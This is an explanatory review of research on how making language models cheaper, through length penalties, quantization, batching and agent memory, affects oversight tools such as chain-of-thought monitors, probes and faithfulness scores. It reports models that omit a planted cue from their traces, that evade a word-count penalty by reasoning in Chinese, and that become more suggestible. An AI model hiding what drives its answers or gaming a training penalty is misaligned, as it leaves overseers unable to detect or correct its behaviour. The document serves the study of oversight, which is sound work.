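# Trade-offs between means of AI oversight when models are made more efficient

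## What overseers rely on and how efficiency changes affect it

AI oversight is the work of finding out what an AI system does and whether that matches what its developers intended. It depends on properties of the system. For example, reviewers can read a model's reasoning if the model writes it out in English, and investigators can repeat an incident if the model returns the same output on a second run. Developers keep changing their models to reduce cost, delay or memory use. Some of these changes, whether in training, in architecture or in how a company runs the model for its customers, also alter the properties that overseers use. They can make a model harder or easier to check even if nobody intends this and the model's aims stay the same.

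### How a model produces text, and where the money goes

A large language model is a neural network with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, that are set during training. It reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To write, the network passes the text so far through a stack of layers and computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the network again. A thousand-token answer therefore takes about a thousand consecutive runs.

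Many current models write a good deal of working text, called a chain of thought or reasoning trace, before they answer. OpenAI's developer guide *Reasoning models* explains that customers pay for these tokens although they cannot see them. If a model reasons for 3,000 tokens and then gives a 300-token answer, the customer pays for about 3,300 output tokens, according to a thread on the company's forum, *How are reasoning tokens, cached tokens, input tokens, and output tokens counted*. At the $10 per million that *How much does reasoning cost?* quotes for GPT-5, now an older model, the bill is 3.3 cents, of which 3 cents is for reasoning. The most obvious way to save money is to shorten the reasoning, for instance with a length penalty, a term in the training reward that favours brief traces. Developers can also move reasoning out of the text. A model with recurrent depth, also called a looped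 transformer, runs the same layers several times before it produces each token, so more of the work happens before any word appears.

The cost of a single token depends on the hardware. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, gives a formula for the simplest case, one chip and a short text:

time per token = the larger of (p × N / B) and (2 × N × b / C)

Here N is the number of parameters, p the number of bytes per parameter, B the speed at which the chip reads its memory, C its arithmetic speed, and b the number of requests it handles together. The first term is the time to read every parameter from memory. The second is the time to do the arithmetic, which takes two operations per parameter for each request. The chip does both at once, so the slower one determines the total time.

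The formula shows the effects of two efficiency changes. Quantization stores the model's numbers with fewer bits, for example 4 instead of 16. This shrinks a model with 70 billion parameters from 140 gigabytes to 35 and cuts the reading time by the same factor. Batching handles many requests together, so that one reading of the parameters serves all of them. Chip time per token falls as the batch grows, until arithmetic takes as long as reading (b = pC/2B). Beyond that point, a larger batch makes everyone wait longer without reducing chip time per token. At that ideal batch size, arithmetic alone determines the chip time per token, so in this simple model quantization mainly makes responses faster, unless the chip also computes faster at low precision.

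The formula leaves out stored context. A transformer, the type of network behind nearly all leading models, stores intermediate results for every token it has processed. It has to read this store, called the KV cache, for each new token. Long texts therefore cost more, and OpenAI's price list has separate rates for short and long contexts. The context window limits how many tokens a model can work with in one request, and OpenAI's help pages advise customers to leave room in it for reasoning. Agents, which are models that carry out a task over many steps with tools such as a web browser or a code runner, fill the window quickly. Their developers summarise old material, drop it, or move it into a separate store. Agent memory is whatever an agent stores and reuses across steps or sessions.

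Developers have a strong incentive to make models more efficient. Erdil notes that the total cost of running models now rivals, and in some cases exceeds, the cost of training them. The *Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, warns that technical and commercial pressures could end the insight into models that overseers now get from reasoning text.

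### Four oversight affordances

An oversight affordance is a property of an AI system that lets people check it. The term appears in *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues), a report from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). The institute's summary, *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, lists three occasions for checking: audits before release, monitoring during use, and investigation after an incident. Four affordances matter most for efficiency changes, and their usefulness varies across the three occasions.

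The first thing overseers rely on is **readable reasoning**. A monitor is a person, model or classifier that examines a system's reasoning, actions or internals for signs of trouble. According to *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), developers now commonly use a language model as the monitor, and it reads the agent's actions, its chain of thought, or both.

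*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) gives a structural reason to read a model's chain of thought. Within a single pass, information moves only from earlier layers to later ones. A result from the last layers can reach the first layers only if the model writes it down as a token and reads it back in. Any sufficiently long chain of dependent steps must therefore go through the text, which serves as the model's scratch memory. Models also tend to use words there in their ordinary senses because they learned from human writing, though this isn't guaranteed. On easier tasks, a model may write out its reasoning only out of habit. Reasoning that fits within a single pass may leave no trace in the text, so in those cases a harmless-looking chain of thought is weak evidence that the reasoning was harmless.

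Four terms describe how good this evidence is.

*Monitorability* is how well a monitor can detect a given property of a model's behaviour from the evidence it sees. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines it more broadly, as the degree to which people can tell what a system is doing and whether it works as intended. Under either definition, a monitorability score applies to a particular monitor with particular evidence. For example, a strong monitor that reads the full trace may easily catch an agent that a weak monitor would struggle to catch from its actions alone.

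*Faithfulness* is how accurately a trace reflects what determines the model's answers. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) points out that nobody can measure it directly, because that would require understanding the network's internal computation well enough to compare it with the trace. Researchers instead use indirect tests, such as altering the trace and seeing whether the answer changes. Different tests measure different things, so a faithfulness score means little unless the reader knows which test produced it.

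Emmons and colleagues propose measuring *legibility* and *coverage* instead of faithfulness. Legibility is whether a person can follow the trace, and coverage is whether the trace contains all the reasoning needed to reach the output. A language model grades each from 0 to 4. A trace can have one property without the other. For example, a full derivation in an unreadable code has high coverage but no legibility, while a clear English sentence that only announces an intention to solve the problem is legible but has no coverage. The grading uses only hard tasks that the model got right, because on an easy task the model may have reached its answer first and written the trace afterward. Neither score establishes faithfulness, since a model could write a complete and readable derivation of an answer it reached some other way.

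**Readable internals** are the second affordance. Activations are the numbers inside a network while it processes an input. A probe is a small classifier trained on human-labelled examples to detect one property in the activations, such as whether a statement is honest. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) breaks activations into a large set of separate features that researchers can inspect and name. Only a few features are active at any moment, and each ideally has one meaning. Jordan Taylor, summarising the AISI report, writes that simple probes have begun to enter production use while more advanced tools remain largely experimental. Both kinds of tool learn from the activations of one particular model, which matters once that model changes.

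Overseers rely on **tests that remain valid for the deployed copy**. Safety test results can differ from the behaviour of the system in use for two reasons. First, a model may recognise a test and behave differently in it. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* discusses this problem and the company's need to keep checking that test results carry over to deployment. Second, a developer may test the original model and then make it more efficient, for example by quantizing it, so that customers use a slightly different model. Even a perfectly realistic test of the original does not measure the effect of that change.

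**Reproducibility** is the ability to rerun a system and get the same output (exact reproducibility) or the same rates of behaviour (statistical reproducibility). OpenAI's post describes a practice of the statistical kind, in which the company has models continue recorded conversations from the same point. For agents, a separate model simulates tool responses using recorded calls and a snapshot of the files. Repeated runs show how an agent tends to act from that point, but not why it acted as it did on a particular occasion, and they require a saved starting point.

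Audits before release rely mostly on valid tests and readable internals, although reasoning text helps testers notice when a model has recognised that it is being tested. Live monitoring needs evidence quickly, so reasoning text and probes suit it. Investigators depend on reproducibility and on whatever reasoning and memory was logged.

OpenAI's monitoring system uses several of these at once. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists its layers, and NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* describes how they work. Probes on the model's activations screen activity using little compute, and a random 5 per cent of what they pass still goes on to further review. A reviewing model then reads the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use. If it flags something, an investigating agent reconstructs events from the available transcripts. Because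 of the probes' sensitivity, two kinds of activity skip them and go straight to the reviewer: reinforcement learning runs, in which OpenAI's most advanced models train on rewards, and internal use of its coding agent Codex. For both, the reviewer runs each time a turn ends, and also when an agent replaces older material with a summary to make room in its context window. This timing makes sense because the summary may omit information the reviewer needs. Quantization could disrupt the probes, shorter reasoning would give the reviewer less to read, and a lossy memory would leave gaps in the record the investigator works from.

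### Three situations behind the word "trade-off"

People often speak of a trade-off between efficiency and oversight, and the word covers three situations that call for different responses.

In an *exchange*, one affordance rises while another falls. For example, if a model does more of its reasoning in repeated internal passes, its written trace would show less of that reasoning, but the intermediate states might be easy for a probe to read. Overseers would then have to determine whether the probe detects the same kinds of misbehaviour as the trace did, and how often.

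In a *plain loss*, an affordance falls and only cost or speed improves. If batching makes a model give different outputs to identical requests, the developer saves money but an investigator gets nothing in return. The trade may still be reasonable, and the savings could help oversight if the developer spends them on more monitoring. Sometimes it is fairly clear what avoiding the loss would take. OpenAI's paper *Monitoring Monitorability* reports that a smaller model that reasons at greater length can match a larger one that reasons briefly and be easier to monitor, but it uses more computing in total.

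In a *misfit*, a tool stops working on the changed model even though the property it measured is still there. A probe trained on the 16-bit original may give wrong scores on the 4-bit copy because the activations have shifted slightly. Retraining the probe takes labelled examples, compute and time. Until someone retrains it, the probe is dangerous because it still returns scores and nothing in them shows that they are wrong.

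Refitting the tool and measuring its accuracy again is a fair way to tell whether the tool no longer fits the model or the information it relies on has been lost. If its accuracy recovers, the information is still there. If not, the information may be gone, or reading it may require a better tool.

Some real losses can also be repaired. A slower serving method might make outputs repeatable again, and a company can pay to keep fuller logs. But asking the model afterwards to explain itself doesn't recover reasoning it never wrote down, because the reply is new text rather than a record of the original reasoning.

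None of these situations requires a change in what the model is trying to do. Korbak and colleagues write that models that reason in internal states limit what people can see "even absent any optimization pressure", meaning even if nothing in training rewards concealment. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that some architectural changes improve a model's ability to reason without written text. A developer could run the same alignment tests before and after such a change, get the same scores, and still have lost much of the evidence its monitors used. Efficiency changes may also alter the model's behaviour.

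### Five changes and the questions they raise

Each of the five main efficiency changes could help or hurt overseers, and most could do both. We cannot determine which effect is larger by argument alone, so the possibilities are best treated as empirical questions.

| Efficiency change | Possible gain for overseers | Possible loss for overseers |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter reasoning | Is a brief trace easier to review? | Does it leave out steps that the model still relied on? |
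| Reasoning inside the network | Can probes read the intermediate states? | Does reasoning that once appeared as text now leave none? |
| Lower numerical precision | Can more auditors afford to run and study the model? | Do probes, SAEs and safety tests from the original still hold for the copy? |
| Batched serving | Do cheaper tokens pay for more monitoring? | Does the output depend on which other requests share the batch? |
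| Agent memory | Does a written memory show what the agent carried forward? | Do summaries and deletions remove what an investigator would need? |

A readable memory or a clearer trace would give overseers new evidence directly. Lower precision and batching mostly save money, which improves oversight only if someone decides to spend it on auditors, monitors or logs. Any losses to oversight take effect as soon as the changed model goes into service, without a further decision.

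## Training models to reason in fewer words

Developers usually shorten a model's reasoning through reinforcement learning. The model attempts a problem many times, a program scores each attempt, and training makes the high-scoring attempts more likely. If the score depends only on the final answer, a long reasoning trace doesn't lower it. If the score also penalizes length, the model learns to drop text that doesn't help it get the answer right, including some that may matter to a monitor. For example, a sentence in which the model admits that a user's opinion swayed it doesn't help make the answer correct, so the length penalty favors traces that omit it.

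The results so far conflict on whether models do leave such things out. Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (CoT stands for chain of thought), shortened the reasoning of three open models with three rewards that target length in quite different ways, and measured how the traces changed.

### Three ways to reward brevity

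All three models learned through group relative policy optimisation, a form of reinforcement learning in which the model writes a group of answers to each problem. Training reinforces the answers that score above the group's average. If every answer gets the same score, the model learns nothing from that problem.

Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *ThinkPrune*, set a hard limit of L tokens. The training software cuts each attempt off at the limit and looks for an answer in what remains:

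reward = 1 if the first L tokens contain a correct final answer, otherwise 0

Under a 4,000-token limit, a correct answer that runs over scores zero, the same as a wrong one. A correct answer of 500 tokens scores the same as one of 3,900, so the model has no reason to shorten answers that already fit. A very low limit would make most attempts fail at first, so Hou and colleagues also tried lowering it in stages, from 4,000 tokens to 3,000 and then 2,000. With this schedule, the average output of a small model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, fell from 10,355 tokens to 3,574 on four sets of maths problems, while its accuracy rose from 56.8 to 57.4 per cent. The larger QwQ-32B roughly halved its output and lost about three points of accuracy. The limit applies only in training, and the small model still wrote 5,631 tokens on average on the hardest of the four sets.

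Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, put a target length in the prompt instead, for instance an instruction to think for 1,000 tokens. The reward falls with the distance from the target:

reward = c − α × |target − length|

Here c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and Aggarwal and Welleck set α to 0.0003. With a target of 1,000 tokens, a correct answer of 1,500 tokens scores 1 − 0.0003 × 500 = 0.85. A correct answer of 500 tokens also scores 0.85, so the reward encourages padding a short trace as much as trimming a long one. Training used targets between 100 and 4,000 tokens, so a user can choose a length later. A variant, L1-Max, treats the target as a soft ceiling. A correct answer scores 0.5 at the ceiling, more if it is shorter and less if it is longer.

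Commercial developers also use this method. The *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025) describes training that Korean model for about 300 steps on the exact-length reward and then about 100 on the maximum-length version, with budgets from 1,024 to 16,384 tokens.

The remaining reward, from Kimi Team, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Kimi k1.5*, compares each answer's length with the other answers to the same problem. Lewis-Lim and colleagues call it the group length penalty and give the length term for a correct answer as:

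λ = 0.5 − (length − shortest) / (longest − shortest)

The full reward is 1 + β × λ, where β sets how much length matters. Suppose the model writes three correct answers of 400, 800 and 1,200 tokens. The range is 800 tokens, so the length terms are:

- 400 tokens: 0.5 − 0/800 = 0.5
- 800 tokens: 0.5 − 400/800 = 0
- 1,200 tokens: 0.5 − 800/800 = −0.5

A wrong answer never earns a bonus for being short. Its length term is λ or zero, whichever is lower, so a wrong answer of 400 tokens would get 0 and one of 1,200 tokens would still get −0.5.

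Correct answers of 40, 80 and 120 tokens would produce the same three terms. As long as lengths vary, each group has a longest answer, so this reward keeps favouring shorter traces throughout training. ThinkPrune stops favouring them once the answers fit within its token limit.

### Measuring what a trace is worth

Lewis-Lim and colleagues measure faithfulness with normalized simulatability gain (NSG), a score that Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, introduced. The idea is that a good account of why a model gave one answer should help an observer predict its answers to similar questions. A second model, the predictor, sees a question and the tested model's answer to it. It then guesses what the tested model will answer to a related question, once without the explanation and once with it. NSG is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation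 delivers:

NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

Suppose the predictor guesses right 60 per cent of the time without the explanation and 70 per cent of the time with it. The gain is 10 points out of a possible 40, so NSG is 0.25. A score of 1 would mean perfect prediction, and 0 would mean the explanation was no help. An explanation that misled the predictor, lowering its accuracy to 56 per cent, would have an NSG of −0.1.

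The choice of related questions matters. Random edits to the wording often produce implausible cases, and questions that are too far apart test what the model happens to know. If a model's explanation is that a hummingbird outweighs a pea, an observer still can't tell how it would compare a pea with a dollar bill. Mayne and colleagues take their questions from real datasets, pairing records that differ in at most two features, such as two patients with the same profile except for age. Across 18 models, they found gains of 11 to 37 per cent, mostly from the explanations that models give users, and they drew the same conclusion from reasoning traces.

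The highest possible NSG depends on how consistently the model answers. Many models give different answers when asked the same question twice. If a model gives its most common answer only 85 per cent of the time, nobody can predict its answers with more than 85 per cent accuracy, however good the explanation. In the example above, this would cap NSG at (0.85 − 0.60) / 0.40, or about 0.63. A fall in NSG can therefore mean that the trace became less informative or that the model became less consistent.

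To measure monitorability, Lewis-Lim and colleagues plant a cue in the prompt and test whether a monitor that reads only the trace can tell that the cue changed the answer. Their score, g-mean squared, comes from OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability*. It uses rates over many runs because, when a model gives the answer that the cue suggested, nobody knows whether it would have given that answer anyway.

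Suppose a model picks a certain option in 20 per cent of runs without the cue and in 50 per cent of runs with it. The cue accounts for 30 of those 50 points, so at least 60 per cent of the cued answers are due to it. A monitor ought to flag at least that share. If it flags only 45 per cent of the cued answers, its adjusted detection rate is 0.45 / 0.60 = 0.75. (The rate can't exceed 1.) The score then takes account of false alarms:

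g-mean squared = adjusted detection rate × √(A × B)

A is the share of runs without the cue that the monitor correctly does not flag. B is the same share for runs with the cue in which the model did not give the cued answer. If A is 1.00 and B is 0.81, the square root of A × B is 0.9 and the score is 0.75 × 0.9 = 0.675. A monitor that flags everything or nothing scores 0. The adjustment is generous in one respect, since a monitor that flags 60 per cent of the cued answers gets the full detection score even if some of them are the wrong ones.

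### Faithfulness fell, mostly because answers became erratic

Lewis-Lim and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B and Olmo3-7B with each of the three rewards, using about 2,200 competition maths problems. They tested the L1 models with targets of 512, 1,000 and 3,000 tokens, giving five settings for each model and 15 in all. They tested faithfulness on seven tasks unrelated to maths. In six of them, the model predicts something about a person from a short description, such as whether a patient has heart disease or an employee will leave. In the seventh, it chooses whom a self-driving car should spare.

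The table gives NSG for each setting, with the model's consistency in brackets. Consistency is the share of ten repeated answers that match the model's most common one. All figures are percentages.

| Training | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-4B | Olmo3-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 29.8 (90.9) | 32.7 (89.1) | 38.4 (91.9) |
| ThinkPrune | 29.6 (91.3) | 29.0 (87.9) | 38.5 (91.5) |
| Group length penalty | 33.1 (90.9) | 23.0 (84.9) | 29.7 (88.8) |
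| L1, 512 tokens | 30.6 (89.4) | 24.6 (88.0) | 21.5 (84.7) |
| L1, 1,000 tokens | 26.4 (89.3) | 24.3 (87.1) | 21.3 (84.4) |
| L1, 3,000 tokens | 25.3 (87.8) | 26.4 (86.2) | 20.3 (83.2) |

NSG fell significantly in 11 of the 15 settings, and trace length explains little of this. Across the settings, the change in NSG correlated at 0.87 with the change in consistency but only 0.46 with the change in trace length. With the group penalty, Qwen3-8B wrote traces of around 350 tokens, and its NSG rose. With L1's longest target, Olmo3-7B wrote traces nearly three times as long, and its NSG fell by 18 points. Among the three L1 targets, the longest gave the least consistent answers on every model.

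Some of the correlation with consistency is built into the measure, because erratic answers lower the ceiling on NSG. Lewis-Lim and colleagues estimated that the lower ceiling accounted for more than half of the loss in eight of the 11 settings. The other three all used Qwen3-4B. In two of that model's L1 settings, the ceiling accounted for only about a quarter of the loss, so most of the decline has some other cause. The traces themselves may have become less useful.

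The clearest example is a task of predicting diabetes from patient records. The original Olmo3-7B followed a simple rule, answering yes for every patient whose glucose was in the diabetic range and no for 99 per cent of the rest, and it gave glucose as the deciding factor in its traces. After L1 training with a 1,000-token target, it answered yes in 91 per cent of samples for patients in the diabetic range, about half the time for prediabetic patients and a quarter of the time for patients with normal glucose. Its consistency on this task fell from 99.4 to 83.5 per cent, and NSG fell from 76.7 to 11.8. The traces still presented prediabetic glucose as the main risk factor, so a reviewer would get roughly the same account from them as before, even though the model no longer followed it reliably.

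I would call this a change in the model's behaviour more than a loss of evidence.

 Repeated sampling would reveal it, whereas closer reading of the traces would not.

The traces did get worse in one kind of case, where a small change to the question changes the model's answer. These cases reveal the most about what the model relies on. Even before training, reading the traces lowered the predictors' accuracy on them by 2 to 3 points. In one pair, for example, two patients differed only in genetic risk, which was low for the first and medium for the second. The original Olmo3-7B answered no for the first and yes for the second. Its trace for the first patient set genetic risk aside and settled on glucose, so all three predictors who read the trace wrongly expected another no. All three guessed correctly without it. After efficiency training, the traces lowered accuracy on such cases by a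 further 3 to 8 points in 10 of the 15 settings.

NSG did not fall significantly in four settings. ThinkPrune shortened traces by 42 per cent on Qwen3-8B and 29 per cent on Olmo3-7B with no drop in NSG, and L1's shortest target did no measurable harm on Qwen3-8B. The group penalty cut Qwen3-8B's traces by 65 per cent and raised NSG from 29.8 to 33.1. Some settings that got worse overall still improved on individual tasks. When Qwen3-4B predicted the outcome of bank marketing calls, L1 training raised its consistency from 74.7 per cent to between 83 and 85 per cent, and NSG rose by around 20 points.

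Eight of the 11 losses come from L1, but these are harder to interpret because the L1 runs damaged the models' general ability. On a standard maths test, Olmo3-7B's accuracy fell from 92 per cent to between 67 and 71. It also barely responded to the length targets, writing 1,231, 1,292 and 1,422 tokens on average when asked for 512, 1,000 and 3,000. A model damaged in this way may well answer erratically for reasons unrelated to brevity. But such damage can't explain all the losses, because the group penalty left Qwen3-4B's maths accuracy intact and still lowered its NSG by almost 10 points.

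### Planted influences mostly stayed visible

The monitorability tests used two sorts of cue. The first was information about the user's leanings, which tested for sycophancy, the tendency to adjust an answer to what the user wants to hear. The model had to help a user with a decision or give a view on a contested question, such as whether clean-energy tax credits are sound policy. The user's leanings appeared either in a short profile or in raw emails, chat messages or browsing history. The second cue was a misleading sentence added to a medical exam question, which always favoured a wrong option, for instance by saying that most colleagues preferred it.

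Sycophancy stayed detectable even when traces were up to 70 per cent shorter, and no trained model scored more than 0.08 below its original. The shortest traces still opened with a summary of the user's profile and connected the answer to it. That makes some sense, since a model has to work out what a user thinks before it can tailor an answer to them, and it can record this in one sentence.

The medical cues were harder to follow. Most trained models lost 0.1 or less, but all three models trained with L1's 512-token target lost more than 0.2. Qwen3-4B, for example, fell from 0.87 to 0.62. Absolute trace length again did not predict the score well. Olmo3-7B at this target wrote longer traces than Qwen3-8B did after ThinkPrune, yet it scored 0.49 against 0.83. Lewis-Lim and colleagues found that the loss correlated at 0.68 with how much training had shortened the traces relative to the original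 model's.

The kind of pressure may matter as well as the amount. On general-knowledge questions, the group penalty cut Qwen3-4B's traces from 2,221 tokens to 490, close to the 399 reached with L1, but it caused no comparable drop on the medical cues. Qwen3-4B also lost 20 points of maths accuracy at L1's shortest target.

Lewis-Lim and colleagues looked at the medical answers that followed the cue and found that its influence became hidden in two ways. Sometimes the model stopped mentioning the cue. For example, one question concerned a 15-year-old with muscle rigidity and a high temperature after surgery. The right treatment was dantrolene, but the cue suggested that doctors most often choose cyproheptadine. The original Qwen3-8B chose cyproheptadine and named the cue as its reason. The compressed version also chose it but gave only clinical reasons. The monitor judged that Qwen3-8B had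 ignored the cue in 40 per cent of such answers at the 512-token target, up from 6 per cent.

In other cases, Qwen3-4B argued for an option on clinical grounds and mentioned the cue only afterwards, remarking that colleagues had correctly identified that option. The share of such traces rose from 11 to 37 per cent. The monitor did not flag them because its instructions were not to count a cue that the model used only to check a conclusion it had already reached. A monitor with stricter instructions could flag these traces, but it would probably also raise more false alarms. No change to the instructions would help with traces that never mention the cue.

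The monitorability score also doesn't measure how often a cue changes a model's answer. Training made no model noticeably more sycophantic, but it made some more suggestible on medical questions. With the group penalty, the cue about what doctors most often diagnose shifted Olmo3-7B's answers by 39 percentage points, up from 25. If a cue influences more answers and a monitor catches the same share of them, the monitor will miss more in total.

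These tests used single questions and models of at most 8 billion parameters. Lewis-Lim and colleagues also wanted to test agents with hidden objectives, but even 32-billion-parameter models couldn't complete the tasks reliably enough.

### Why other experiments disagree

MacDermott and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning under pressure*, penalised the number of words in a trace and found no consistent effect on monitorability, as Lewis-Lim and colleagues report. However, their models got around the penalty by reasoning in Chinese, which doesn't put spaces between words, so a simple word counter would record very few. For an overseer who reads only English, such a trace is worse than a long English one, even if a language model monitor can still read it. Kaufmann and colleagues (2026) predicted that length penalties would reduce monitorability and confirmed this, though only in toy tasks.

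In a short experiment from early 2026, training models to reason in fewer words made their reasoning traces more likely to show the influence of a hint. Two researchers trained Qwen3-4B and Nemotron-Nano-8B on maths with a penalty that applied only to correct answers and grew with their length relative to other correct answers. They then gave the models multiple-choice questions with a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours a certain option. Among answers that switched to the hinted option, they measured the share whose traces used the hint as a reason. That share rose as the penalty became stronger and as training went on, even though the most compressed version of Qwen3-4B wrote only about 15 per cent as much as the original.

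One possible explanation is that short traces acknowledge hints more often anyway, and training just produces more of them. The researchers estimated that this would leave about 59 per cent of the increase unexplained at the strongest penalty, and they had no convincing account of that remainder. Less reassuringly, in a code-editing test, a heavily compressed model often left out parts of the program that it only had to copy, and a judge that read the traces could not detect this.

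The same researchers re-examined the models from Arora and Zanette's *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently* (2025), which had reported that a length penalty reduced faithfulness. When they searched the traces for words from the hint, as that paper had done, they largely reproduced its numbers. When they instead asked a language model whether the answer depended on the hint, faithfulness rose with the penalty, reversing the paper's conclusion. The two measures can disagree when a model mentions the professor from the hint and then decides to think independently. A keyword search counts that trace as faithful, but the stricter language-model judge does not.

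Other researchers had noticed that monitorability often improves early in ordinary reinforcement learning, without anyone aiming for it. In *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026) found that this improvement depends heavily on the training data, and that room for longer answers may reduce it. They trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B on maths with three limits on answer length. The average monitorability score was 0.36 with a limit of 4,096 tokens, 0.34 with 6,144 and 0.29 with 8,192. Most of the difference came from code and maths questions, while scores on general questions hardly changed. The limit works much like ThinkPrune's, so the result fits with ThinkPrune being the gentlest method in the later comparison. However, the experiment used only one small model and one training set. Their score multiplies detection and clearance rates directly, so its values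 aren't comparable with those of Lewis-Lim and colleagues' score of the same name.

Xiong and colleagues found some clues about the cause. Monitorability tended to be higher when the model's responses varied less and when it attended more to the prompt, as measured by its attention weights. Monitorability was lower when the answer attended more to the reasoning. They warn that this pattern could create false confidence. The test cues are in the prompt, so a model that sticks closely to the prompt may mention more of them even if its answer depends no more on its written reasoning. The same mechanism could have raised acknowledgement of hints in the early-2026 experiment, but nobody has tested that.

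Differences between models account for some of the disagreement. The same group penalty raised NSG by 3 points on Qwen3-8B and lowered it by 8 to 10 on the other two models, so a researcher who tested only one model could have reached either conclusion, depending on the model.

Length penalties also differ in the behaviour they encourage. ThinkPrune doesn't penalise answers that are already short, and L1 can reward padding. A group penalty keeps favouring shorter answers, however short they already are, and a penalty on word count can encourage a model to switch languages. Two experiments that both report penalising length can therefore have taught their models quite different habits.

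The main reason the findings disagree is probably that they use different measures. Acknowledging a hint takes one sentence, which fits in a short trace. Scoring well on NSG takes much more, because the trace has to convey how the model weighs several features and the model has to stick to that weighting. The early-2026 experiment included only answers that had switched to the hint, so it could not have detected false alarms or a general rise in erratic answers. Training could make a model more open about hints but less predictable on medical records. A developer who wants to rely on traces for a particular purpose would need to test its own model for that purpose before and after the length training.

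### Grading legibility and coverage

All these tests need a planted cue or a set of related questions, but the legibility and coverage score of Emmons and colleagues needs only the traces a model already writes, so it is easy enough to run on every new version. A legibility grade of 0 means gibberish or a language other than the prompt's, so MacDermott's models would have lost marks for switching to Chinese. A coverage grade of 2 means several important steps are missing. The score does not penalize long-windedness or abandoned approaches.

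Emmons and colleagues tested the grader by deliberately damaging good traces. Encoding the text or rewriting it in an invented language lowered the legibility score, while deleting steps lowered coverage but often left legibility unchanged. They then graded five models on hard problems, and all five scored at least 97 per cent on legibility and 95 per cent on coverage. These scores leave little room for improvement, so a developer would mainly be watching for declines.

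Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, found such a decline when they applied a length penalty to GPT-OSS-120B, a far larger model than those in the other experiments. They combined the two grades into one score, the square root of their product. On difficult science questions, the score fell from 3.794 to 3.617 after 100 training steps and to 3.480 after 200. It fell from 3.869 to 3.628 on competition maths, and only from 3.958 to 3.872 on a broader set of questions. These losses are modest on a four-point scale, but they grew as training went on.

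The case of the 15-year-old surgical patient shows why a high score doesn't establish faithfulness. The compressed model's argument for cyproheptadine was readable and led to its answer, so the two scales give a grader little reason to mark it down. But the argument never mentioned the cue that had produced the answer. In practice the grader would never see this trace, because the method keeps only correct answers and the medical cues always point to wrong ones. Emmons and colleagues add that their score does not replace tests against models that try to evade monitoring.

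Anwar and colleagues also tried to repair the damage with further training. For each output, they compared how likely the model was to produce it after its own trace and after other traces for the same prompt. They rewarded a trace more the more it raised that likelihood, which favours traces that contain what the output depends on. On the science questions, this recovered 56 per cent of the lost score while keeping 80 per cent of the token savings. On competition maths, it recovered only 24 per cent of the lost score and kept 73 per cent of the savings. A developer can recover part of the loss by giving up some of the savings, but this doesn't improve traces the model has already produced.

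## When less reasoning text helps the reviewer

Shorter reasoning traces may each disclose less and still serve overseers better, because overseers can read more of them on the same budget. Whether oversight improves depends on how many of the traces the budget covers and how much each one reveals.

### The review-budget model

The simplest way to compare the two effects is to multiply them:

share of violations caught = share of traces read × detection rate per trace read

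A violation is anything the monitor should flag, and the detection rate is the share of violations in the traces it reads that it flags. The formula assumes the monitor picks traces at random. If the budget is counted in tokens, the share of traces it reads is the budget divided by the total length of all traces, up to a maximum of 1.

In an example with invented numbers, a company's agents produce 10,000 traces a day, and 100 of them contain a violation. Each trace is 3,000 tokens long, and the monitor catches 80 per cent of the violations it reads. After length training, each trace is 1,000 tokens long, but the monitor catches only 60 per cent, because some traces no longer mention the details that revealed the violation.

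| Daily reading budget | Long traces read | Violations caught | Short traces read | Violations caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 million tokens | 20% | 16 | 60% | 36 |
| 15 million tokens | 50% | 40 | 100% | 60 |
| 22.5 million tokens | 75% | 60 | 100% | 60 |
| 30 million tokens | 100% | 80 | 100% | 60 |

At the smallest budget, short traces more than double the catch. Once the company can afford to read everything, they cost it 20 catches a day. Short traces win whenever

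detection rate (short) / detection rate (long) > share read (long) / share read (short)

The left side is 0.60 / 0.80 = 0.75 at every budget. When the budget is too small to cover all the short traces, the right side equals the ratio of the lengths, 0.33, and short traces are the better choice by a wide margin. Beyond that point, the right side rises with the share of long traces the monitor could have read, reaching 0.75 at 22.5 million tokens. If short traces are at least as revealing as long ones, they are never the worse choice.

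Real reductions can be much smaller than the one in the example. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra outscored GPT-6 Astra on a benchmark of professional projects with 22 per cent fewer output tokens. If reasoning shrank in proportion, a fixed budget would cover 28 per cent more traces, and overseers would gain only if lost disclosures left the detection rate above 78 per cent of its old level.

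When Lewis-Lim and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with a 512-token target, the model's monitorability score on medical cues fell to 71 per cent of the original, while its reasoning traces on general-knowledge questions shrank to less than a fifth of their original length. If that score is a fair stand-in for the detection rate, a reviewer who can read very little text would still catch more problems with the shorter traces, because they could read more of them.

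### What else fills the budget

A monitor reads an agent's commands and their results as well as its reasoning. Suppose the commands and results add 5,000 tokens to each record in the example. Length training then cuts the record from 8,000 tokens to 6,000, a ratio of 0.75, which matches the fall in detection. Short traces now perform as well as long ones at small budgets and worse at large ones. Shorter reasoning therefore helps most when a system reasons at length but takes few actions.

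Reading more traces also produces more false alarms, which someone has to clear. If the monitor wrongly flags 2 per cent of innocent traces, the 6-million-token budget yields about 40 false alarms a day with long traces and about 119 with short ones.

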